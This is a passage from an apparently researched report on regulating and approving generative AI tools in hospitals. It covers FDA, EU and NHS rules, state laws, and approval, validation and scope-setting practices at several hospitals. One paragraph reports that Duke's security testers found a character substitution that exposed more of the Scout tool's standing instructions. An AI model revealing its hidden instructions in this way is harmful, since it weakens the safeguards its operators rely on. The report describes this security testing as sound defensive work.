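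### Applying the criteria to two tools

An assistant that drafts replies to patients' messages may or may not be regulated as a medical device, depending on the message. A reply about parking has no medical purpose, so it doesn't need to meet the exemption criteria. A reply to the patient who forgot her blood thinner is harder to classify. To draft an answer for the nurse, the assistant reads only text and a medication list, which fits the first two criteria. Nurses count as health professionals, and the FDA's exempt examples include software that helps a professional assemble discharge instructions. A draft that listed the options for a missed dose, cited the drug's label and showed the prescription it relied on would have a good chance of qualifying for the exemption.

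A draft that told the patient to take one tablet at nine would be riskier for the vendor. The FDA would overlook a single instruction like this only if no other option were appropriate, and that depends on the drug, which the patient did not name. The nurse also has only three hours to check the draft. A vendor that wanted to stay clearly outside device law could exclude dosing questions from the product.

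Removing the nurse who reviews the draft could also change the product's legal status, even if the model's output stayed the same. If the vendor designed the product for an unlicensed receptionist to approve replies, the user would not be a health professional. If the software sent replies by itself, its recommendations would go straight to patients, and the FDA states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device.

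A tool that advises patients directly fails the third criterion, however good its advice is. The FDA may still choose not to act, as it does with some low-risk software under its other policies. The agency lists an app that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose as a device. Marty Makary, its commissioner in January, described software that merely provides information as free of FDA oversight. A symptom chatbot falls between the two. Covington notes that earlier drafts of the guidance proposed leniency for some patient-facing tools, but that the FDA left this out of the 2022 and 2026 versions.

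By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none based on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The agency still did not oversee commercial chatbots, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

### Useful tools and unsupervised chatbots

Supporters of light regulation argue that it makes tools cheap and lets patients choose. *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, points to Doctronic, which charges $4 to renew a prescription in Utah under a waiver of state law, and to several products that companies announced within days of the January guidance. It also cites an estimate that widespread use of AI could save 5% to 10% of US health spending, but the estimate does not show how much of those savings would be lost if regulators reviewed the tools first.

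The case is stronger for tools that clinicians use. Doctors in the NOHARM trial did better with GPT-5.4 than without AI, so a long wait for approval could also have harmed patients. Unclear rules can hold back products as well. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that many companies are sticking to features that device law doesn't cover until the FDA explains what it requires, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig".

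The Petrie-Flom Center writers want the FDA to regulate health chatbots as devices, because a falsely reassuring answer can delay treatment. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that commercial chatbots are one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA used to be too cautious about low-risk software, but worry that it may now be putting innovation ahead of patient safety, especially for risk scores that nobody has properly validated.

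The critics are most persuasive about patient-facing chatbots. The FDA can justify exempting decision support because a professional is there to check it, but a patient at home has no professional to check a chatbot's advice. In practice, the agency supervises chatbots least in this setting. It is less clear that patients are worse off, since people in Bean's experiment chose a service about as well with chatbots as without them. But a company can release a chatbot to millions of people without showing anyone outside the company evidence that it is safe.

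The FDA began to consider new rules in August 2026 with *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the discussion paper's approach would rate each function by how serious a wrong output could be and by what the software does, from giving information to acting entirely by itself. A maker might first test its product on standard questions, like those in a medical exam, and then on real or simulated patients.

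Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the maker would have to test the finished product, even if another company supplied the underlying model. This fits Fraile Navarro's retest, in which changing only the form of the answer changed how often models missed emergencies.

The FDA also asks how to handle conversations that start with information and gradually turn into instructions (Hall Render, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight*, 2026). These are difficult for a law based on intended use because the patient can change the subject at any time, while the maker states the purpose only once.

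The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a news report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports rating risk this way but wants to exclude software that falls outside the legal definition of a device (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Health care groups want makers held responsible for safety and performance because, they argue, makers are best placed to evaluate their own tools, Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. Until then, hospitals have to buy under the January guidance.

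### Device law and the AI Act in the European Union

European law also begins with the manufacturer's intended purpose. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is generally in class IIa or higher, and it is in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess such software before the manufacturer can sell it. The regulation has no equivalent of the US exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review, so a tool that an American hospital can buy without any regulator's involvement may need a certificate in Germany.

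The AI Act adds a second set of duties for high-risk systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if a notified body has to assess the device. The Act also separately lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, build in ways for people to oversee it, and write instructions for use. The deployer must follow those instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend use and alert the provider if it finds a serious risk. The deployer's duties resemble governance boundaries, except that the provider's instructions partly determine them.

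A hospital can also become a provider without intending to. If it uses a general-purpose chatbot for a high-risk purpose such as emergency triage, the Act can treat the hospital as the provider, with all the provider's duties. A hospital should therefore check a product's intended purpose before using it for something new, even if the software needs no modification.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that was in force by late July 2026 according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), postponed them:

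| Duties | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, including emergency patient triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the old and new dates for high-risk systems. The European Parliament says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are ready. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that providers of systems that interact directly with people did not get this postponement.

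A triage tool that is also a medical device could fall under both of the first two rows, so a hospital would be wise to plan for the earlier date. The law already requires device certification, and the Omnibus does not delay it.

### England's paired safety standards

Device law applies in the United Kingdom too, and England has two safety standards that cover health IT more broadly. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their systems. Both are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical risk management standards*. A hospital's message-drafting assistant therefore needs a safety assessment even if it is not a medical device.

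Under DCB0129, the manufacturer has to identify how its product could harm patients, reduce those risks, and appoint a clinical safety officer, as described in NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The officer, a registered clinician trained in clinical risk management, oversees the safety work and approves the results. The manufacturer then sets out its evidence in a safety case, a written argument that the product is safe enough for its stated use.

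The hospital needs its own clinical safety officer under DCB0160. It must check that the manufacturer has complied, consider how staff will use the product, and carry out its own risk assessment. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells organisations not to adopt technology that does not meet the standards.

Both sides record their findings in a hazard log, which lists each way the system could contribute to harm and what they are doing about it. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* asks suppliers for a log with version control or timestamps, so that reviewers can follow the changes. An invented entry for the missed dose might look like this:

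| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A nurse sees an urgent dosing question too late |
| Possible causes | The assistant classifies the message as routine; nobody is watching the urgent queue in the evening |
| Possible harm | The patient skips or doubles a dose of blood thinner and has a clot or a serious bleed |
| Existing controls | The assistant cannot send replies; the website gives a phone number for urgent questions |
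| Initial risk | Severity: major. Likelihood: medium. Score: 3 out of 5 |
| Further controls, manufacturer | Send any message that mentions a dose to the urgent queue; test this on past messages and report how many it misses |
| Further controls, hospital | Assign a nurse to the queue until midnight; page the on-call pharmacist if a message waits 45 minutes |
| Remaining risk | Severity: major. Likelihood: very low. Score: 2 out of 5 |
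| Evidence | Results of the routing test; four weeks of response times, including weekends |
| Owner | Lead nurse for patient messages |

A late reply could still be fatal, so the severity stays the same and only the likelihood falls. The lower score is a forecast until the hospital's response times support it. The manufacturer can test how well the software recognises dosing questions, but it cannot put a nurse on duty, so neither organisation could complete this entry alone.

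The scores can be hard to compare. *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025), by Safehand, a firm that trains people in the standards, reports that users interpret "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" in many different ways. One hospital might rate the initial risk before taking account of an existing control, such as the phone number on its website, and another might rate it afterwards.

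NHS England is reviewing both standards, and its consultation closed on 11 September 2026. According to the health technology news site HTN, NHS England asked whether other risk management standards should replace them. One reason for the review is that suppliers now develop and update software in short cycles instead of long, planned stages. An assessment done at launch can quickly go out of date if the provider changes the model every few months.

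### State laws that bind hospitals and therapists

US states license health professionals and regulate how they practise, so they can restrict a hospital's use of AI even if the FDA does not regulate the software. In 2026 legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care, and 33 had become law across 22 states by the middle of the year, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker*.

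Some state laws require disclosure to patients. Since January 2025, California's Assembly Bill 3030 has required hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices to label messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information, and to explain how to reach a human. The requirement does not apply if a licensed or certified professional has read and reviewed the message. The blood thinner reply would therefore need a label only if the assistant sent it without the nurse's review. Since January 2026, Texas has required health care providers to tell patients about AI used in their treatment, with some flexibility in emergencies.

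Another California law, SB 243, requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and adds protections for minors, according to the medical education company HMP Global.

Other laws restrict AI in therapy. Illinois and Nevada passed the first in 2025, and five more states followed in 2026, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Illinois bars AI from making therapeutic decisions and from interacting with patients without licensed oversight. Colorado's law, in effect since 12 August 2026, prohibits AI therapy chatbots and limits how psychologists, counsellors and other licensed therapists may use AI. Maine prohibits AI from providing therapy.

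These laws can conflict with what federal regulators allow. Limbic, a participant in an FDA pilot, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent, according to MedTech Dive. The pilot exempts companies from needing authorisation before marketing and lets them collect data on how their products perform in real use. A clinic in Illinois or Colorado could not assume that being in the pilot makes the product legal there. Telehealth companies have to check the rules in each state where they treat patients.

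The federal government is also trying to limit state AI laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge those they consider too burdensome. Manatt's *Q2 Health AI Tracker* (2026) lists xAI's court challenge to Colorado's AI legislation among the developments to watch. An executive order does not repeal state laws, so hospitals have to follow them unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up* advises businesses to treat them as obligations already in force.

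### What the law leaves to the hospital

A US hospital can buy a message-drafting assistant that no regulator has examined, provided the product meets the four criteria for exemption. The exemption requires the software to let a nurse check each draft, but the FDA does not inspect whether the hospital gives her enough time to do so. California's disclosure law exempts reviewed messages from its label but sets no minimum time for the review. The EU's AI Act will require competent people to oversee high-risk systems, but the hospital will have to decide how many it needs on each shift. In England, the hospital must record the risk of a late reply and decide whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable.

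A regulator's approval covers a product's intended use, but the hospital still has to validate the product locally. Owens told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres such as New York University's do much of this checking themselves, but that it is unclear who must make sure a system keeps working over time. A small clinic may have nobody who can do either job.

Model updates are a further gap. According to Covington, the FDA has asked how device makers could detect and respond to changes in another company's model, and it suggests contract terms and technical controls. A hospital that buys exempt software can ask for similar terms, such as advance notice of a new model and time to test it before nurses see its drafts. The hospital has the most leverage before it signs the contract.

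## How does a hospital decide whether to approve a system?

A US hospital that buys a message-drafting assistant under the device exemption may be the first organisation outside the vendor to examine it. Hospitals design their own approval processes, and researchers know little about how well those processes work. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of research on clinical AI in use, found many papers that call for clear ownership and rules for retiring a system, but little direct evidence of what organisations do in practice.

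Some hospitals have described their approval process in detail, including Stanford and Duke in the United States, Bonn in Germany and Saint-Luc in Brussels. The table combines their practices into one route for the drafting assistant, starting with a request from the nurse in charge of patient messages. Hospitals differ in who can refuse a system, so the last column shows only one reasonable arrangement.

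| Step | Evidence the hospital needs | Who may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The problem, the staff and patients involved, and what happens to each draft; an entry in the hospital's inventory of AI systems | The AI team, if an existing tool already does the job |
| Ownership | Named people for the clinical use, the budget and the software | The department, by declining to own it |
| Sorting by risk | The worst likely result of a wrong draft, and whether anyone could still correct it | The AI committee, if the use is too dangerous to consider |
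| Privacy and security | A map of where messages go; results of attempts to extract data | The data protection and security officers |
| Equity | Quality of drafts for different groups of patients and languages | The ethics reviewers |
| Local validation | Graded drafts for the hospital's own past messages | The clinical owner |
| Silent trial | Drafts for live messages that no nurse sees, compared with the replies nurses sent | The clinical owner |
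| Limited pilot | Corrections, response times and incidents in one clinic | The AI committee |
| Decision | All of the above, with running costs | Senior management |

### Intake and ownership

Stanford's process begins with a meeting between its data science team and the clinician, researcher or vendor who wants the system (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, *Standing on FURM ground*, 2024). Together they define the problem, look for existing alternatives, and diagram the workflow, marking each point where the output would lead to an action. For the drafting assistant, the diagram would have to show what happens to a message that arrives on Friday evening. Stanford requires an assessment of every AI system it considers deploying, so it also has a record to consult when someone asks which AI systems it uses, as California's Attorney General did in 2023.

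Stanford then identifies three owners: a representative of the clinical service, someone who controls the budget and someone responsible for the software. A hospital that delays identifying owners may have to stop a working system. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* (2026) describes a large hospital in Hebei, China, that introduced three AI-supported services over 18 months and temporarily suspended one because nobody had settled who had the authority to update it.

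### Sorting requests by risk

A hospital that gave every request the same scrutiny would waste months on appointment reminders or wave through something dangerous. In *Self-regulating the use of large language models in clinical practice*, a comment article, Mohammad, Jimenez-Solem and colleagues (2026) propose four tiers based on potential harm:

| Tier | Examples | Required controls |
|---|---|---|
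| Low | Explaining asthma to patients; scheduling appointments; drafting a vaccination campaign | Local operating procedures, approved prompt templates, and human sign-off before anything goes outside the hospital |
| Moderate | Summarising a record for a clinician; answering questions about drug interactions; checking symptoms | A clinician's review before the output enters care, training in automation bias, audit logs and periodic quality reviews |
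| High | Suggesting an individual treatment plan; writing discharge summaries; automating replies to patients about their care plans | Formal clinical validation, a defined intended use, approval by several disciplines, continuous monitoring, control of model updates, and regulatory assessment where it applies |
| Critical | Prescribing or diagnosing autonomously; a mental health chatbot without clinician oversight | No routine use without extensive regulatory approval, safety trials, explicit consent, real-time human override and independent safety monitoring |

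The tiers are a proposal that no trial has tested, and some placements are doubtful. Symptom checkers are in the moderate tier, where the main control is a clinician's review, but a patient at home has no clinician to review the output. Patil and colleagues give symptom checkers a higher rating, which seems more accurate. The critical tier also includes research on patient datasets, where the main danger is to privacy, so hospitals would probably want a separate route for research.

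The drafting assistant falls into several tiers, from low for a reply about parking to high or nearly high for the missed blood thinner. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* bases its tiers on the consequences of an error and on whether staff could reverse the decision, and it notes that the same output may be acceptable in one setting but not in another. The hospital could therefore approve the assistant within weeks for replies about appointments and wait for better evidence before approving it for replies about medicines.

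### Reviewing security, privacy and equity

*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Duke's health system approved Scout, a tool that answers a clinician's question about one patient's record and links each claim to its source. The health system's security office reviewed Scout from January to April 2026. Its testers tried to extract one patient's data from another patient's record and could not. They found that an unusual character substitution revealed more of Scout's standing instructions than Duke intended, and that nobody could independently verify the audit logs. Duke fixed both problems before the wider launch. The security office approved Scout on 3 April, and the compliance office and the committee that oversees algorithms at Duke confirmed their approval on 27 April.

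The security review did not cover whether Scout's answers were medically correct. In the same month, clinicians evaluating a discharge summary task noticed that the model sometimes misread written dose descriptions and calculated the wrong totals. The totals looked plausible, so only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the mistake. Duke changed the task to have the model copy medication details word for word and forbade dose calculations, and later added the same rule to Scout's standing instructions for all users. The error never reached a patient's chart, but a hospital that treated security approval as the last step would have missed it.

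To assess equity, Stanford's ethics reviewers interview developers, clinicians and patient representatives, and sometimes administrators and IT staff. They ask whose data trained the model, who would benefit and who is responsible if it fails. One proposed model predicted which cancer patients would make an unplanned emergency visit. Its training data came from patients who had gone to the emergency department, so it might have directed more help to people who already seek care than to those who don't. For the drafting assistant, the reviewers might compare drafts for patients who write fluent English with drafts for patients who write in another language or don't know medical terms.

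### Stanford's test of usefulness

A tool can pass all of these reviews and still not be worth having. Stanford's FURM assessment (the name stands for fair, useful and reliable models) gives more weight to this than the risk tiers do. It has three stages:

1. **What and why.** The team defines the use, estimates its usefulness by simulation, projects its costs and carries out the ethics review.
2. **How.** The team plans how to test the model on Stanford's data, connect it to existing software, train staff and assign owners.
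3. **Impact.** The team designs a silent trial, a live trial and a monitoring plan, including when to update or retire the model.

The simulation accounts for how much work the staff can do. If the drafting assistant correctly marked 60 messages as urgent in one evening but the nurse on duty could answer only 40, then 20 patients would still wait. The hospital could help them by adding a second nurse but not by making the model more accurate.

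By 2024 Stanford had completed the first stage for six proposals, and its leadership had advanced two. One was a screening tool for narrowed arteries, mostly in the legs, that would affect about 1,400 patients a year. The other was a tool to improve documentation and billing codes for about 35,000 inpatients. Leadership did not advance a tool for spotting a serious type of heart attack in the emergency department, because it would affect only about 150 patients a year and the cost for each would be high. The tool for cancer patients, which received a negative recommendation, would have required full-time nurses to contact a small group. The team tells requesters what changes might reverse such a recommendation, and for this tool it suggested including patients with other types of cancer.

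Stanford also considered GPT-4 for drafting replies to patients' messages. The team decided it didn't need a usefulness estimate or financial projections and reviewed only the ethics, so that a pilot could start. In hindsight that looks like a mistake, since an evaluation elsewhere found that drafted replies did not measurably reduce workload. A pilot may test this better than a simulation, but only if the hospital measures the time nurses spend on messages.

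Callahan and colleagues work at Stanford and designed FURM themselves. They report which projects it advanced, but not whether patients benefited. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026), Stanford still used FURM in January 2026, and its top executives sat on the governance committees instead of waiting for a report.

### Why a hospital has to test the system itself

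A vendor may offer a hospital a high benchmark score or an FDA authorisation as evidence, but neither shows how the system will perform on that hospital's patients. Researchers led by Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto looked for trials and publications on the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for three, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026). Manufacturers may hold unpublished results, but a hospital cannot rely on them without seeing them.

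*The silent trial* (2022) describes how far a model's performance can fall on new patients. A team had developed a model to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. In earlier testing its AUC was 0.90, meaning that 90% of the time it gave a higher score to a randomly chosen infant with an obstruction than to one without. The team then ran it on new patients as they arrived, without showing clinicians the predictions, and the AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The new infants differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and the image format had changed. After the team corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

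That model was not a language model. A modern language model would probably cope better with a change in format, but it can still fail because of how one hospital stores its data. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a case at Saint-Luc in Brussels, where a physician noticed that a new assistant had left out pathology results. The hospital had not indexed them correctly in the interface that the assistant used. Testing the model on medical exams could not have revealed this fault.

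Local validation usually starts with past cases. For the drafting assistant, nurses and pharmacists could grade drafts for several hundred old messages, with extra dosing questions because those are the most dangerous. If reviewers find no dangerous draft among *n*, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. With 300 clean drafts, as many as 1% could still be dangerous. At that rate, a hospital that receives 50 dosing questions a week would get about one dangerous draft every two weeks. Reviewers at Duke checked 187 of Scout's claims and found nothing made up, but by the same rule the true rate could still be as high as about 1.6%.

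The hospital next runs a silent trial, in which the assistant drafts a reply to every new message but nurses answer as usual and never see the drafts. Afterwards, reviewers compare the drafts with the nurses' replies and count how many urgent messages the assistant labelled routine. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap, which such trials can help to fill.

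*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS team that took this approach with software that reads chest X-rays. Local governance teams were able to approve the trial as a service evaluation because the software's output could not affect anyone's care. The NHS team used the results to choose the software's settings and to prepare the safety case that DCB0160 requires.

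A hospital may learn little from a vendor's claim that its product has passed a silent trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review that found no clear guidelines for these trials and huge differences in how teams conduct them and what they measure. A silent trial also cannot show whether nurses will check the drafts properly, because nurses don't see the drafts during the trial.

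### From a pilot to a decision

A pilot puts the output in front of staff for the first time, so the hospital should keep it small until it knows more. Duke does this for SmartTasks, which are instructions that a clinician saves in Scout and can reuse on other patients. The evidence it requires increases with the number of users:

| Number of users | Evidence Duke requires |
|---|---|
| One | Nothing further, but the clinician must check every output |
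| About 1 to 5 | More than 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, in at least five patient cases |
| About 6 to 20 | At least 30 graded runs, which also cover safety; teaching material; a central review |
| Everyone eligible for that use | Governance approval and continuing automated checks |

The process sensibly exposes few people to a task while there is little evidence about it, but the thresholds are weak. With five cases, a task has to succeed in all of them, because four out of five is only 80%. A task that fails one case in four would still pass about 24% of the time on any one measure. Even thirty runs without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%. Tests this small can expose a poor task but can't reliably expose a rare, serious error. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had independently validated the thresholds. By August 2026 clinicians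 had saved 752 SmartTasks, and two had completed approval for the whole health system.

After the pilot, the hospital can approve the drafting assistant as requested, approve it for fewer uses or reject it. If the assistant drafted good replies about appointments but not about doses, the hospital should exclude dosing questions and state what evidence would change that decision. If nurses spent longer correcting drafts than they would have spent writing replies, the hospital should reject it, even if every reply they sent was safe.

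### Bonn's radiology platform

University Hospital Bonn wanted its radiologists to be able to use a language model on reports that contained patients' names. It ran an openly available model, DeepSeek-R1, on its own server and blocked the server from contacting the outside world. The stated use was help with radiology text, without autonomous clinical decisions. In *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*, Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026) list what each part of the hospital contributed or demanded:

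| Body | Condition or contribution |
|---|---|
| Board of directors | Provided the funding and the formal basis for running the platform |
| Data protection officer | Required an assessment of data flows and safeguards, and deletion of chats after at most 30 days |
| Information security officer | Required a live audit and separate documentation of the software, access controls and security measures |
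| Works council, which represents employees | Required that use remain voluntary and that the hospital not collect usage statistics to monitor staff |
| Compliance department | Classed the hospital as a deployer under the AI Act and required a course in AI literacy before anyone could log in |

In July 2025, 22 radiologists used the platform for a week with ten prepared prompts. They then reported any critical errors they had seen, meaning errors that could have harmed a patient if left uncorrected. They reported none for six of the ten tasks, including translation and simplifying reports for patients. The worst task was writing a report's conclusion from its findings, where three of the 16 radiologists who tried it saw at least one critical error. Unlike translation, where the report already contains all the content needed, writing a conclusion requires judging which findings matter.

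The radiology pilot's numbers are small, and only two people used the translation prompt. Radiologists could not report errors they had failed to notice. The platform is now the basis of an official service for a hospital with more than 10,000 employees, most of whom do work the pilot did not test. None of the conditions that Nowak and colleagues list sets a maximum error rate. The hospital's officers protected patients' data and employees' rights thoroughly, but left users mainly responsible for the accuracy of the output. Deleting chats within 30 days protects privacy, but a doctor who discovers an error two months later may no longer be able to see what the model wrote.

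### Saint-Luc's assistant in the health record

Saint-Luc built its assistant into the Epic health record, using Alibaba's Qwen3 model on the hospital's own server. The assistant finds and summarises information in a patient's documents, drafts notes and searches medical literature. The ethics committee classed the project as a practice study, so the hospital could use the assistant in live care without a formal clinical trial protocol. The data protection officer advised on a privacy assessment, and physicians who act as "champions" for the record system reviewed the assistant in a one-hour session. The medical leadership then jointly authorised it. Saint-Luc also notified the Belgian medicines agency that it was using the assistant as an in-house medical device, which European law lets hospitals build for their own use.

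The pilot lasted a month and involved 28 senior physicians from nine specialties. Eighteen used the assistant daily, and five tried it and stopped. Between May and October 2025, after the hospital opened it to physicians, nurses and students, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations.

These figures show that staff wanted the assistant. Griot and colleagues chose not to measure time savings or clinical outcomes, and their evidence on errors comes from voluntary ratings. In the pilot, physicians rated 5.8% of the answers, 25 positively and 22 negatively. They reported only one hallucination, a statement that the team was considering palliative care, which was true but not in the record. After the launch, users rated fewer than 1% of answers. The pilot physicians were senior volunteers, who may have caught mistakes that a student would miss.

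In the pilot, a quarter of the conversations asked for possible diagnoses, although physicians had mainly requested better access to information. One physician asked why a patient's oxygen level had fallen, and the assistant suggested tuberculosis, which the team had not considered. That may have helped the patient, but suggesting a diagnosis is riskier than finding an old test result. Saint-Luc had classed the assistant as a IIa device, so it had at least planned for more than a search tool. Another hospital might approve a "record assistant" as a moderate-risk summariser and only later learn that its doctors use it for diagnosis.

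### Cost and delay

Many hospitals would not have the money or staff to do all of this. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $200,000 to integrate a single AI model into a workflow. Stanford has its own data science team, but it had only enough staff to complete one stage of one assessment a month. Saint-Luc paid $400,000 for its server, which is also used for other work, and Griot and colleagues say most hospitals could not afford such a server. They estimate a smaller model would need hardware costing less than $50,000.

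The models are getting cheaper. Duke's estimated model fees were about $131,000 for 80,465 tasks over eleven months. The median cost of a task fell from $1.35 in February 2026 to $0.09 in September, partly because Duke stopped letting users search a patient's whole history at once. The cost of having pharmacists, security testers and nurses review a system will not fall like that, and a small hospital may have no such staff to spare.

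Hospitals can reduce the work by sharing it. Stanford offers its FURM templates and simulation software to others, although most of the assessment is interviews and financial analysis that each hospital must do itself. A small hospital could choose a product that a larger one has already tested, ask for the full results, and focus on its own messages and staffing. Two nurses could grade 200 drafts in a few afternoons. If even that is too much, the hospital should keep to low-risk uses, because it cannot tell whether the riskier ones are safe.

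Delay also means that patients go without any benefit from the system in the meantime. Duke shortened the wait by continuing its limited launch during the security review and by letting clinicians write SmartTasks for themselves without a separate approval for each. Going from the first trial to general access still took ten months, which is reasonable for a system that reads whole patient records but far too long for one that rewrites parking instructions.

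### When staff use unapproved tools

Staff who need help with their work may use AI before the hospital approves it. According to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), 72% of physicians report using healthcare AI professionally, while nearly one-third of US hospitals have built generative AI into their health records. This gap suggests that a hospital that hasn't approved any AI tools should not assume its doctors aren't using them. The gap doesn't measure unapproved use, though, because physicians may have approved tools outside the record.

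Using an unapproved tool bypasses every control in the approval process. A nurse could paste the message about the missed blood thinner into a chatbot on her own phone and copy the answer into her reply. The patient's information would leave the hospital, and if the answer were wrong, nobody investigating later would know where it came from.

When ChatGPT came out, Stanford did not know whether staff would put patient information into it. Healthcare Innovation reports that Stanford built a secure chatbot, Secure GPT, and opened it to the whole organisation. Staff could experiment without sending records to an outside service, and Stanford could see what they used the chatbot for. Stanford then built ChatEHR, which connects a model to the patient's record, and automated frequent requests.

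A secure chatbot protects the data, but its answers can be just as wrong as a public chatbot's, so the hospital still has to say which uses it forbids. A hospital also should not approve a dangerous system because staff might otherwise use something worse. If it rejects the drafting assistant for dosing questions, it should explain why to the nurses who asked for it and give them a faster way to reach a pharmacist, since the messages that led to the request will keep arriving.

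## How are limits on scope written and enforced?

If a hospital approves the drafting assistant for questions about appointments but not medicines, it has to say so in a scope statement that a nurse, the vendor and an auditor should all interpret the same way. The approved scope is usually narrower than the vendor's intended use because the hospital has tested the product on fewer tasks and patients than the vendor sells it for.

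### What a scope statement contains

Limits on scope can be specific, as in a study of Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), which interviews patients by text chat. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that AMIE questioned about 100 real patients before their urgent care appointments at a Boston primary care practice between April and November 2025. Patients had to be adults with English as their main language, a computer rather than just a phone, and a single complaint that triage staff had already judged not to be an emergency. The team excluded pregnant patients because of the ethics board's rules, and mental health complaints because nobody had validated AMIE for them. Because each exclusion has a reason, the hospital knows what would have to change before lifting it.

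A physician watched every chat live, with instructions to interrupt if there was a risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress about the chat, potential for clinical harm, or a request to stop. No physician had to stop a chat. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) gives a later count of 98 patients and reports that the physicians corrected or added to as many as six of the chats. With no stops in 98 chats, the true rate of stops could still be about 3%, and it might be higher among patients the study left out.

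A hospital's own statement needs similar lines, plus some that a short study can do without. Ko (2026), in *From principles to practice*, lists version management, human verification and limits on what a generative system may write to the record. For the drafting assistant, an invented but complete statement might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Draft replies to messages that patients send through the hospital's website, for a nurse to edit and send |
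| Permitted subjects | Appointments, directions, opening hours, and preparing for tests if the hospital's leaflet does not mention medicines |
| Forbidden subjects | Diagnosis, test results and all advice about medicines |
| Rule on doses | The assistant never changes a dose. This covers edits to a prescription and any wording that tells a patient to take more, less or none of a medicine, or to take it at a different time |
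| Users | Registered nurses in the patient message team who have completed the training |
| Patients included | Adults registered with the general medicine clinic who write in English |
| Patients excluded | Anyone under 18, pregnant or receiving cancer treatment; messages from relatives |
| Data it may read | The message and earlier messages in the same thread, the patient's appointments, the hospital's leaflets |
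| Actions it may take | Save a draft for the nurse; mark a message as urgent. It may not send, book, order or edit anything |
| Escalation | Any message about a dose, a side effect, bleeding, chest pain, trouble breathing or self-harm goes to the urgent queue with no draft. A nurse reads it within an hour, and the system pages the on-call pharmacist after 45 minutes |
| Hours | 7 a.m. to midnight. At other times the website shows a phone number instead of the message form |
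| Version | The model and standing instructions that the hospital tested in November 2026. Drafting stops if either changes, until the team has repeated the tests |
| Owner and expiry | Lead nurse for patient messages. Drafting switches off on 30 June 2027 unless the AI committee renews it |

The rule on doses needs to define a change in dose, because a dose can change in two ways. Someone can edit the prescription, or a message can lead a patient to take a different amount. For example, "Take the missed tablet now" changes how much the patient takes tonight without changing the prescription.

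Writing out the rules also exposes conflicts between them. This statement allows the assistant to help patients prepare for tests, but a colonoscopy leaflet may tell them to stop taking iron tablets a week before. An assistant that quoted that instruction would break the rule on doses, so the statement excludes any leaflet that mentions medicines. The hospital could instead let the assistant copy approved passages word for word.

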